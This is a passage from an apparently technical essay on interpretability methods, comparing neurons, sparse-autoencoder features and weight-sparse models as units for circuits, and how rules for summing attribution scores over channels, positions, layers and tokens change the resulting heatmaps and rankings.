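$$xW_1W_2 = (xW_1O)(O^{-1}W_2)$$

The two versions compute the same function with different hidden coordinates, so nothing in the function favours either set.

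An activation function that works on each coordinate separately breaks this symmetry. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, 1) instead, so the network would compute something different. A privileged basis is a set of coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way.

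*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats the neurons of convolutional networks and transformer MLPs as a privileged basis, and uses the word "neuron" only for coordinates in such a basis. It gives word embeddings and the residual stream as examples without a privileged basis. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports the explanation with experiments in which the choice of activation function determined which directions the activations tended to align with.

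*Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) rotates the residual stream, builds the reverse rotation into the matrices that read from it, and gets the same results to within about $10^{-14}$. The only obstacle is the normalization step between the stream and those matrices.

Training could favour the stream's own axes even though the architecture doesn't require it. One possible cause is Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its step size for each coordinate separately. The effect appears to be small. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared models that differ only in their random starting weights and found that their residual streams differ by what looks like a uniformly random rotation. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched each coordinate in one language model with the most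 similar coordinate in another, using 627 sentences. The average correlation on held-out sentences was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, so the axes aren't completely arbitrary. But individual coordinates are a poor basis for a unit-by-unit explanation if they match across models only slightly better than random directions do.

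### Neurons that respond to several things

Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may respond to unrelated things, in which case researchers call it polysemantic. One GoogLeNet channel, for example, responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study of image networks in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. It also describes a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons responded to 3.6 recognizable patterns on average. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread over many neurons.

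A polysemantic neuron's score can be correct but hard to interpret, because it doesn't show which of the neuron's patterns was present, though the prompt often helps identify it. Arora and colleagues scored neurons on 10,000 addition problems and found one that contributes when the sum ends in 7 and hardly ever otherwise. An automatic description of the same neuron, based on ordinary text, mentions years such as 2017. Another neuron contributes when the sum ends in 1, and its description concerns the word "and" before lists. Someone who relied on the descriptions would have dismissed both neurons as irrelevant to arithmetic.

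How neurons compare with learned features also depends on how strongly the neurons are responding. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used an automated test of how well examples of a unit's activity distinguish it from other units. Neurons did about as well as learned features when the test used each neuron's strongest responses, but noticeably worse when it used the full range of responses.

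### Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues measured how much the choice of coordinates matters for circuits. Each MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, whose values are the MLP activations. A matrix called the down projection turns these into the MLP output, 4,096 numbers that the block adds to the token's running vector. Only the activations have privileged coordinates, because they come from a nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features used the outputs, which partly explains why neurons compared poorly.

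The task was subject-verb agreement. After an opening such as "The secretaries near the cars", the verb must agree with "secretaries". For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues scored every unit on 300 pairs of singular and plural openings. They built circuits of many sizes from the highest-scoring units and measured the circuits' faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs.

With integrated gradients as the score, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. There are 3.5 times as many activations as outputs, so the number of coordinates can't explain this. The activations' scores were more unequal, so a few activations accounted for more of the effect. The highest-scoring outputs were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring activations were spread throughout the model. Arora and colleagues hypothesize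 that the activations' privileged basis explains the difference. Rotating the activations at random and measuring how much the circuits grow would test this directly.

With integrated gradients, neurons still performed somewhat worse than learned features. RelP eliminated this difference and needed one backward pass instead of ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the features of sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. Activations also outperformed outputs in tests without paired sentences, in tests with ablation to zero instead of to the average, and in two Gemma 2 models.

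RelP's advantage seems to depend on the size of the unit. On a benchmark with whole heads and MLP blocks as units, RelP and plain attribution patching both had an average distance of 0.08 from perfect faithfulness. The better of two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10.

Many neurons in the agreement circuits had a plausible role. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages at the subject position. At the last token, where the model chooses the verb, the important neurons are in the final layers. One of them has a strongly positive activation on the English "it" and a strongly negative one on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neurons in this kind of MLP can have positive or negative activations, and Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating the two as separate units.

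Agreement is a simple behaviour with a known answer, so it may make neurons look like a better unit than they are for other behaviours. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched the same model for small groups of neurons that do the same job across many prompts. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer. On 3.3%, this was true for at least twelve layers. These low figures don't contradict Arora and colleagues, because a group had to recur across prompts to count and the search may have missed some.

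### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Answering the question about Dallas takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier work had used learned features to trace such questions in another model. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from their 257 for the Dallas question. These 23 fell into the same six categories as in the earlier work: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

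This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they chose the 23 by hand and already knew the categories. They had also removed 12 neurons that were active on every task.

Interventions provide better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of one category at a time by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six categories, all except "state". When they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of another state. They then changed only the highest-scoring "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions of this kind, and for most of them could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. So a single neuron can matter for the second step in general, not just when the answer is Austin.

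### Which "neuron" a paper scored

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library that uses "neuron" for both activations and outputs, which can hide the difference between them. By default it scores the MLP where the block reads from and writes to the residual stream, because this takes less computation and treats MLPs and attention the same way. A "neuron" is then one coordinate of the stream. Users who want the hidden neurons have to select another setting.

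| | Hidden neurons | Residual coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Where the software reads them | After the activation function, before the down projection | After the down projection |
| Setting in CircuitKIT | `post_act` | `mlp_out` (default) |
| Usual symbol for their number | $d_{\text{mlp}}$ or $d_{\text{ffn}}$ | $d_{\text{model}}$ |
| Number per layer in Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 4,096 |

If a paper doesn't say where in the network its neurons are, readers may be able to tell from the index numbers. Shilov and colleagues list neuron 14182 of layer 12 in Llama 3.1 8B, which can't be a residual coordinate because there are only 4,096 of those. An index below 4,096 could belong to either a residual coordinate or a hidden unit of the MLP. The total number of neurons also helps. They count 86,016 in six layers, or 14,336 per layer, which is the width of the MLP's hidden layer.

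CircuitKIT also scores "attention neurons", the individual channels of a head's output. No activation function acts on these channels separately, so one could rotate them within the head and undo the rotation in the next matrix. Their individual scores therefore have the same problem as those of residual coordinates.

### Learned features

Instead of accepting the network's coordinates, a researcher can train a second model to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

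$$x = \sum_k f_k d_k + e$$

Each feature $k$ has a learned direction $d_k$ and an activation $f_k$, which is zero for most features on most inputs. The error $e$ is the part the dictionary does not reproduce. The formula omits a constant offset. A related model, the transcoder, predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, so it replaces the block's computation.

Multiplying both sides by the gradient $g$ gives the scores:

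$$x \cdot g = \sum_k f_k\,(d_k \cdot g) + e \cdot g$$

In the example with activations (3, 1) and gradients (1, −1), suppose the active features are (1, 0) with a strength of 1.8 and (1, 1) with a strength of 1. Together they reproduce (2.8, 1), which leaves an error of (0.2, 0). The features have scores of 1.8 and 0, and the error has a score of 0.2. The three scores add up to 2 as before, but a tenth of the total comes from the error, which has no interpretation.

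Learned features provide units for the residual stream and attention outputs, which have no privileged basis. They can also separate concepts that neurons mix, because a dictionary can have far more entries than a layer has neurons. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), one dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features, of which about 12 million are ever active.

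Shabalin and Piotrowski found examples of that separation. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they identified the unit that best detected the phrase and checked whether the unit responded most strongly to that phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the units were learned features, and for almost none when they were neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each respond to several things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded to "red" alone. But Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the original model represents such features. A dictionary trained on text may pick up regularities in the text that the model never uses.

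The error term is the most obvious drawback. Arora and colleagues included it in circuits as an extra unit, which keeps the total correct but leaves that part unexplained. One remedy is to train the dictionary end to end, so that the model's predictions stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. This targets the errors that affect the output, which may not be the largest ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a more accurate reconstruction can preserve predictions less well. They kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and trained one linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did worse on both measures.

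A concept's score can also depend on the size of the dictionary of learned features. As the dictionary grows, one concept may split into several narrower features. A general feature may also fail to activate where a more specific one activates instead, which researchers call absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders address these problems by training small dictionaries inside larger ones and requiring each dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't see splitting or absorption in their transcoders by default.

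The objection I would weigh most heavily is that a dictionary is a second model, and it depends on how its own training went.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a dictionary of a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and these made up 13.7% of all feature activity. About half of the 22,000 were near copies of single neurons (the layer has 20,480, counting the two signs separately). Many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions. A different training recipe produced many recurring features that weren't copies of neurons. Still, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that good reconstruction doesn't prove that a dictionary has found the true features.

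Across 13 published transcoders, near copies of single neurons accounted for around half of the learned-feature activity in late layers, but very little in early ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the features that nearly copied known addition neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Neurons are therefore the better starting point for late MLP layers, since they need no second model and leave no reconstruction error. Learned features are more useful in early layers, in the residual stream and for very specific concepts.

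### Training a model with sparse weights

A third option is to change the network itself. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left. (Korznikov and colleagues' model of children's stories restricts the activations instead.)

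Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This makes the stream's axes special too, because a rotation would mix the coordinates and make zero weights nonzero.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

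The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the answer.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs supports an explanation more strongly than faithfulness on the inputs used to derive it.

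Sparse weights can make even single connections interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models. But some units in Gao and colleagues' circuits still respond to several things, especially in harder tasks.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the frontier. Ordinary architectures may also be becoming slightly sparser. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many separate MLPs, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) finds their neurons markedly less polysemantic. In one such model, Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons for 20.1% of the two-word phrases they tested.

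Findings about a sparse model also apply only to that model, unless researchers link it to the model people use. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across a bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other type of mark. The effect was weaker in a second task, where the model had to end a line of code with either a colon or a line break.

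## Adding scores over channels or positions in an image network

GoogLeNet's mixed4d layer has 103,488 neurons, too many to read a score for each, so most explanations of image networks combine the scores. The researcher has to choose which neurons to group, usually all those in one channel or all those at one position, and a rule for combining their scores. Papers often mention the rule only in passing, but it can change which channel ranks highest.

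### How the rule changes the ranking

This example uses invented scores for three channels at four positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A | 6 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Channel C | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six common rules turn each row into one number. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
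|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 1 | 8 | 7 | B, C, A |
| Mean | 0.25 | 2 | 1.75 | B, C, A |
| Sum of the positive scores | 6 | 8 | 7 | B, C, A |
| Sum of absolute values | 11 | 8 | 7 | A, B, C |
| Norm | 7.8 | 4 | 7 | A, C, B |
| Maximum | 6 | 2 | 7 | C, A, B |

Each channel ranks first under at least one rule. If the output is a weighted sum of these neurons, the signed sum equals the drop in output from ablating a whole channel: 8 for B, 7 for C and 1 for A. The signed sum also preserves conservation, since the three channel totals add up to the table's total of 16. But it makes channel A look almost irrelevant, although ablating A's first neuron alone would lower the output by 6.

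The mean is the signed sum divided by the number of positions, so it ranks channels within a layer the same way the sum does. It can rank channels from different layers differently, because the layers' grids differ in size. A channel with a total of 8 has a mean of 0.04 on a 14 by 14 grid and 0.16 on a 7 by 7 grid.

The sum of absolute values measures how much a channel affected the class score in either direction. It gives channel A a large value, but it doesn't show whether A raised or lowered the class score, and small errors accumulate in it. If each of 196 neurons has a random error of 0.1 in either direction, the errors add 19.6 to the sum of absolute values for a channel that otherwise has no effect. In the signed sum, the errors mostly cancel, typically leaving about 1.4.

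The norm also discards signs, but squaring gives large scores more weight, so channel B's evenly spread scores count for less. The maximum uses only the strongest neuron's score and ranks B last, although removing B would do the most harm. The sum of the positive scores measures support for the class but not opposition to it.

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured how much the rule for combining scores matters in language models, where each word enters as a vector and every number in the vector gets a score. They gave a model sentences and their translations and checked whether corresponding words received similar scores. With input times gradient, the average correlation was 0.06 when they combined each word's scores by the mean and 0.72 when they used the norm. Many papers barely describe this step. The higher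 correlation doesn't prove that the norm is more accurate, because the norm of plain activations, which doesn't depend on the output, reached 0.70 on the same test.

*XU-RS* (2026), which explains the uncertainty of language models, ranks tokens by the norm of their scores and uses the signed sum to check that the contributions add up to the right total. The norms aren't expected to add up to that total. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) supplements its signed totals with a variant that ignores the sign of the target's activation, because signed attributions may cancel across examples.

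### The cancellation ratio

One number can show how much a signed sum has hidden. The cancellation ratio compares the size of the sum with the sum of the sizes:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i s_i\right|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

For channel A, the ratio is 1 − 1/11 = 0.91, so most of its neurons' effect cancels out in the total. For B and C it is 0, because the non-zero scores within each channel all have the same sign. A ratio of 1 means the positive and negative scores cancel completely. If every score is zero, the ratio is undefined.

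The cancellation ratio ignores scale. Scores of 0.06 and −0.05 also give 0.91, so the ratio is only informative next to a measure of size. A simple alternative is to report the positive and negative totals separately, which are +6 and −5 for channel A. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the signed sum, the sum of absolute values and the cancellation ratio. For mixed4d, the list would grow from 528 numbers to 1,056.

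The amount of cancellation also depends on whether scores are added over positions or over channels. Adding over positions nearly cancels channel A's −5, but adding over channels at position 2 combines it with only a 2 from channel B. The total there is −3, with a ratio of 0.57, so a signed heatmap would clearly show the opposition. Single channels in real networks such as ResNet-50, another image classifier, also make positive contributions in some places and negative ones in others.

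### What both sets of totals leave open

Even without any cancellation, totals lose information, as the two dog photographs in the first section showed. These two tables follow the same pattern, with channels as rows and positions as columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Changing the rule doesn't help to tell them apart, because the signed sum, the sum of absolute values, the norm and the maximum all give 5 for every row and column. The cancellation ratio is also 0 everywhere. A ratio of 0 means that no scores offset each other, but the totals may still not show which detector was active where.

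There is a general reason for this. Pick any two channels and any two positions, add some amount to two diagonally opposite scores and subtract it from the other two. No total changes. Moving 5 turns the left table into the right one, and moving 2.5 gives a table with 2.5 in every cell. With negative scores the loss can be complete:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ -3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here all four neurons affected the output, but the signed heatmap and the channel list contain only zeros. In this case the cancellation ratio does reveal the problem, because it is 1 in every row and column.

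The 724 position and channel totals for mixed4d aren't all independent. Both sets add up to the same total for the layer, so once 723 of them are known, the last one follows. That leaves

$$103{,}488 - 723 = 102{,}765 = 195 \times 527$$

independent ways to change the neurons' scores without changing a single total. Sometimes the totals are enough anyway. If no score is negative and only one position has a total above zero, every channel's contribution must have come from that position.

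### Averaging before or after multiplying

When a score is a product, the researcher also has to decide whether to combine before or after multiplying. Grad-CAM, a popular method for making heatmaps, first averages each channel's gradient over all positions and then multiplies the channel's activations by that average. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead. For position $p$ and channel $z$, with activation $a$, gradient $g$ and $N$ positions, the two maps are

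$$\text{Grad-CAM}_p = \sum_z \Big( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q} g_{q,z} \Big)\, a_{p,z} \qquad\qquad \text{HiResCAM}_p = \sum_z g_{p,z}\, a_{p,z}$$

HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its gradient and sums the products over channels at each position, which gives the total the first section called $S_{x,y}$. For display, both methods then set negative values to zero and rescale the rest.

Suppose one channel has activations (2, 2) at two positions and gradients (1, −1). The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives 0 at both positions, while HiResCAM gives +2 and −2. The channel's pattern is present at both positions, but it counts for the class at one and against it at the other. Averaging the gradients loses this difference. Draelos and Carin point out that each channel's part of a Grad-CAM map must have the same pattern as the channel's activations, with all signs reversed if the average is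 negative.

Several other heatmap methods differ from these two only in small steps, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives a one-line formula for each. The table applies these formulas to an invented case with two channels. The first channel has activations (3, 1) and gradients (1, −1), so its scores are 3 and −1. The second has activations (4, 0) and gradients (−1, 3), so its scores are −4 and 0. The table shows the results before the final step, which removes negatives.

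| Method | What it does before adding the channels | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Multiplies each activation by its gradient | −1 | −1 |
| Grad-CAM | Averages the gradients over positions, then multiplies | 4 | 0 |
| XGradCAM | Averages the gradients, weighted by activation, then multiplies | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| LayerCAM | Removes negative gradients, then multiplies | 3 | 0 |
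| Grad-CAM Elementwise | Multiplies, then removes negative products | 3 | 0 |

At both positions the evidence against the class outweighs the evidence for it, so HiResCAM's final map is blank. Grad-CAM highlights position 1 because the second channel has a large gradient at position 2, where it is inactive, and this makes the channel's average gradient positive. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM Elementwise also highlight position 1, because they remove the −4 before adding it to the 3. These two methods give the same map whenever no activation is negative. XGradCAM preserves each channel's total, so its map, like HiResCAM's, sums to −2 before negative values are set to zero. But it distributes each channel's total over the positions in proportion to activation, and so it highlights position 2.

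Cai criticizes LayerCAM and Grad-CAM Elementwise for confusing locating an object with explaining a decision. A heatmap for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, shouldn't highlight the cat and the dog in a picture that contains no orchid. But averaging gradients, as Grad-CAM does, may have an advantage, because gradients in deep networks can be noisy or close to zero, while activations reliably preserve the layout of the image. Cai therefore describes Grad-CAM as keeping more of the activations' content but potentially dividing the output incorrectly.

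### When the two maps differ

The layers that follow the chosen layer determine whether the order of operations matters. Draelos and Carin's proof covers the last convolutional layer of a network in which a single fully connected layer computes the class scores. In such a network the score is a weighted sum,

$$y = \sum_{p,z} w_{p,z}\, a_{p,z} + b$$

so the gradient of each activation is its weight, and HiResCAM adds up exactly the terms that the network itself adds up. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with averages that the network never uses.

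To measure the discrepancy, Draelos and Carin trained variants of two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, on photographs with 20 kinds of objects and calculated the distance between each heatmap and the terms of the sum. For Grad-CAM, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The paper lists 0 for HiResCAM in every case, but this follows from the proof and is not an experimental result. HiResCAM's match is exact only for the cells of the last layer's grid. Each cell can respond to a large part of the photograph, so a bright cell doesn't prove that the network used the pixels directly underneath.

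Draelos and Carin also collected 3,750 judgements from crowd workers, who compared the two heatmaps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's area bigger in 71% of comparisons and HiResCAM's in 14%. Potted plants were an exception, with 22% for Grad-CAM and 68% for HiResCAM. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines (31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet variant).

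Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap must not count as evidence for an explanation, because a network may recognize a train by its tracks, and a correct heatmap would then highlight the tracks. In their chest scan examples, HiResCAM indicated that the network had used the lungs for two lung abnormalities, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could wrongly conclude that the network had used the wrong organ.

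But in many common networks, the two methods give the same map at the last convolutional layer. These networks average each channel over all positions before they compute the class scores. Every neuron in a channel therefore has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients over the channel doesn't change them. ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet all have this design, so Draelos and Carin had to modify the first two for their experiments.

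Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026) came across this case in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*. They turned malicious programs into images, trained a classifier to recognize 17 families of malware and compared the two heatmaps. In their illustrated comparison, the heatmaps differed by 0.00000004 on average and by 0.0000003 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. These differences are rounding errors, because the network averages over positions immediately after the last layer, which makes the maps equal on a grid of any size. Bhavikatti and Stamp instead attribute the match to that layer's small grid, which is 7 by 7. Their result therefore doesn't show that the methods agree in general.

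At mixed4d, several more convolutional layers separate the neurons from the average, so the gradients vary by position and the two maps differ. HiResCAM has no guarantee there either. Its map still correctly sums activation times gradient, but that score can be wrong, as the saturation example showed.

### Whether a position has one correct score

A researcher may want to explain a vector, such as all the activations at one position of a later layer, rather than a single class score. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, argue that neuron scores don't determine how much an earlier position contributed to that vector. A neuron-by-neuron method gives the earlier position a separate score for each number in the vector, and the researcher has to choose a rule for combining them. In their example, position a has scores of 1 and −1, and position b has scores of 0.4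 and 0.4.

| Rule | Position a | Position b | More important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 0.8 | b |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0.8 | a |
| Sum of the positive scores | 1 | 0.8 | a |

Nothing in the method that produced the scores favours one of these answers, so Kim and colleagues propose scoring the whole vector directly. Before the activation function, the later vector $v$ is a sum of parts $\hat v_i$, one from each earlier position $i$. The share of position $i$, which they call the sharing ratio, measures how far its part points in the direction of the result:

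$$\mu_i = \frac{\hat v_i \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

For example, if $v = (4, 2)$ is the sum of the parts (3, 0) and (1, 2), the shares are 12/20 = 0.6 and 8/20 = 0.4. The shares always add up to 1 because the parts add up to $v$. To explain a class, the method passes these shares back from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels.

This proposal settles which rule to use, but it still adds over channels, because the dot product is a signed sum that weights each channel by its value in $v$. Cancellation can therefore still hide a contribution. For example, a part of (1, −2) would get a share of (4 − 4)/20 = 0, although it raised one number and lowered the other.

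The main advantage of adding signed scores over channels is that the sum is a dot product, which doesn't depend on the axes. In the previous section, turning the axes changed scores of 3 and −1 into 0 and 2. The signed sum stayed at 2, but the sum of absolute values would fall from 4 to 2 and the maximum from 3 to 2. Summing absolute values or taking the maximum therefore makes sense only where the channels form a privileged basis.

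The argument is weaker when the target is a single number, such as the score for "Labrador retriever". There is then a clear case for the signed sum, because it preserves conservation. Kim and colleagues also accept that neuron scores suit questions about neurons. Their own method still combines neuron scores in two places. It uses a Grad-CAM-style weighted sum to link the last layer to a class, and it takes a norm over channels for image transformers.

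After that weighted sum, the method subtracts the average over all classes and removes negative values. Kim and colleagues tested the removal on 752 images. In VGG16, it raised the share of positive scores that fell on the object from 0.40 to 0.56, but hardly changed the correlation between the pixels' scores and the effect of deleting them, which went from 0.071 to 0.069. Here too, a map that fits the object better isn't necessarily a better account of what the network used.

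### Adding over layers

A heatmap can also combine several layers, and scores can then cancel between layers too. The signed sum over two layers is 0 at a place in the image if every neuron there scores 0 in both, in which case the scores contain no evidence for or against the class. The sum is also 0 if the place totals +5 in one layer and −5 in the other, even though the scores then contain evidence both for and against the class.

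Totals for whole layers can also be low because they leave out the contributions of later biases, which are constants that the network adds whatever the image contains. In a network with ReLU activation functions, the output is a layer's total plus the contributions of all later biases. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, added up activation times gradient over all neurons in each layer of ResNet-50 for a photograph of a gazelle. The network's score for "gazelle" was 18.3, but the totals were negative for many layers. If the biases after a layer contribute 20, for example, that layer's total is 18.3 − 20 = −1.7.

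Grabska-Barwińska gradually removed the biases while retraining the network. Afterwards every layer had the same total, 20.2, which was also the new output. Large regions of the maps no longer switched sign between layers. But the best heatmaps from the network didn't get better, so she concluded that conservation isn't essential for a useful picture. (Conductance avoids the problem with biases in a different way, since it explains the change from a baseline and the constants drop out.)

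To keep layers from cancelling each other, she summed the channels at each position, took the absolute value, rescaled each layer's map to between 0 and 1, and averaged the maps. Positions where the layers' sums have opposite signs therefore still show up in the average, although channels can still cancel within a layer. She tested the maps by removing the lowest-ranked pixels until the classification changed. If a map is accurate, it should be possible to remove much of the image before that happens, and more than with a map made for a different photograph.

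The number of layers to average for the most accurate heatmap depends on the network. In VGG-16, averaging all the hidden layers gave the best results. In ResNet-50, averaging the top two layers worked best, and adding more made the results slightly worse.

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) addresses opposed evidence more directly, in a model that classifies videos. The model divides each frame into patches and processes them in a series of blocks. For each patch, READ computes a signed score from each channel of each block. It measures the scores' agreement as the absolute value of their sum divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is one minus the cancellation ratio. It then multiplies the patch's total score by the square of this agreement.

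Suppose one patch has a single score of 1 and another has scores of 5 and −4. Both totals are 1. The first patch has an agreement of 1 and keeps its total. The second has an agreement of 1/9, so its total shrinks to 1/81, or about 0.01. READ thus separates weak but consistent evidence from strong but opposed evidence. However, it also makes the second patch look like one with almost no evidence. Finding such disagreements would require a separate map of the agreement values, which READ already computes.

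Whether the weighting improves the map depends on the test. Trędowicz and colleagues restored or removed the highest-ranked parts of 2,000 clips from each of two datasets and recorded how quickly the model's prediction changed. When they filled the removed parts with an average colour, weighting by the agreement itself instead of its square ranked both frames and patches better. When they deleted the parts from the input, this weaker weighting still ranked frames better but ranked patches worse.

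## Adding scores over tokens, examples and whole blocks in a language model

In an image network, researchers mostly add scores over channels or positions. In a language model, they commonly add them over the tokens of a prompt, the prompts of a dataset, and the neurons of a block. A typical automated circuit search does all three, since it gives each connection between two blocks one score that covers all tokens and prompts.

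### Cancellation and overestimation across tokens

Researchers who traced circuits by hand usually analyzed each token separately, because an attention head that matters at one token may do nothing at another. Most automated searches instead score each connection between two units, add its scores over all the tokens, and then either keep the connection at every token or remove it at every token.

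*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that can result from adding scores over tokens. The first is cancellation, where positive and negative scores can leave an important connection with a total near zero, so the search drops it. The second is overestimation, where many small effects outrank one large one. For example, a connection that scores 1 at each of 15 tokens has a total of 15 and ranks above a connection with a single score of 10.

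To measure the two errors, they ranked the connections in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification, the task with the two names. Their reference ranking added up absolute values over all tokens and prompts, so positive and negative scores could not cancel. For cancellation, they compared this ranking with one that added signed scores over the tokens of each prompt before taking absolute values. For overestimation, they compared it with one that used only each connection's largest absolute score in each prompt. As a control, they applied the same rule to different subsets of the prompts.

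| | Difference in the top 1% | Control | Difference in the top 10% | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 17.1% | 3.9% | 12.1% | 2.3% |
| Overestimation | 17.5% | 3.6% | 12.4% | 2.2% |

So about one in six of the highest-ranked connections depends on the rule for adding scores over tokens. Cancellation can reorder a list even when it is small overall. In Pythia models, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that it removed only 7 to 13% of the summed absolute scores.

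The test shows that the rules produce different rankings, but not which ranking is right, because Haklay and colleagues didn't compare the rankings with real patches. Whether "overestimation" is an error also depends on whether the circuit can include a connection at some tokens and not others. If a search must keep a connection everywhere or nowhere, and the effects add up, then removing the connection with fifteen scores of 1 does more damage than removing the one with a single score of 10. The ranking becomes wasteful only if the search can choose tokens individually. It could then get an effect of 10 by keeping the second connection at one token, instead of an effect of 15 by keeping the first at fifteen tokens.

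### Scoring connections at each token

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) makes that choice possible. It extends an existing method that applies attribution patching to connections by multiplying the change in the first unit's output by the gradient at the second unit's input. The existing method works when both units are at the same token, because the residual stream carries the first unit's output directly to the second.

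Information moves between tokens only inside attention heads. At each token, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones. These comparisons determine how much of each token's value vector the head copies. PEAP therefore scores query, key and value connections separately within each head. It replaces one of these vectors with its counterpart from the second prompt, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change by the gradient at that output. PEAP thus computes the attention step exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the network.

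The list of candidates grows considerably. When the units are whole heads and MLP blocks, an average prompt in the two-name task has about 593,000 connections in GPT-2 Small and 25.7 million in Llama 3 8B.

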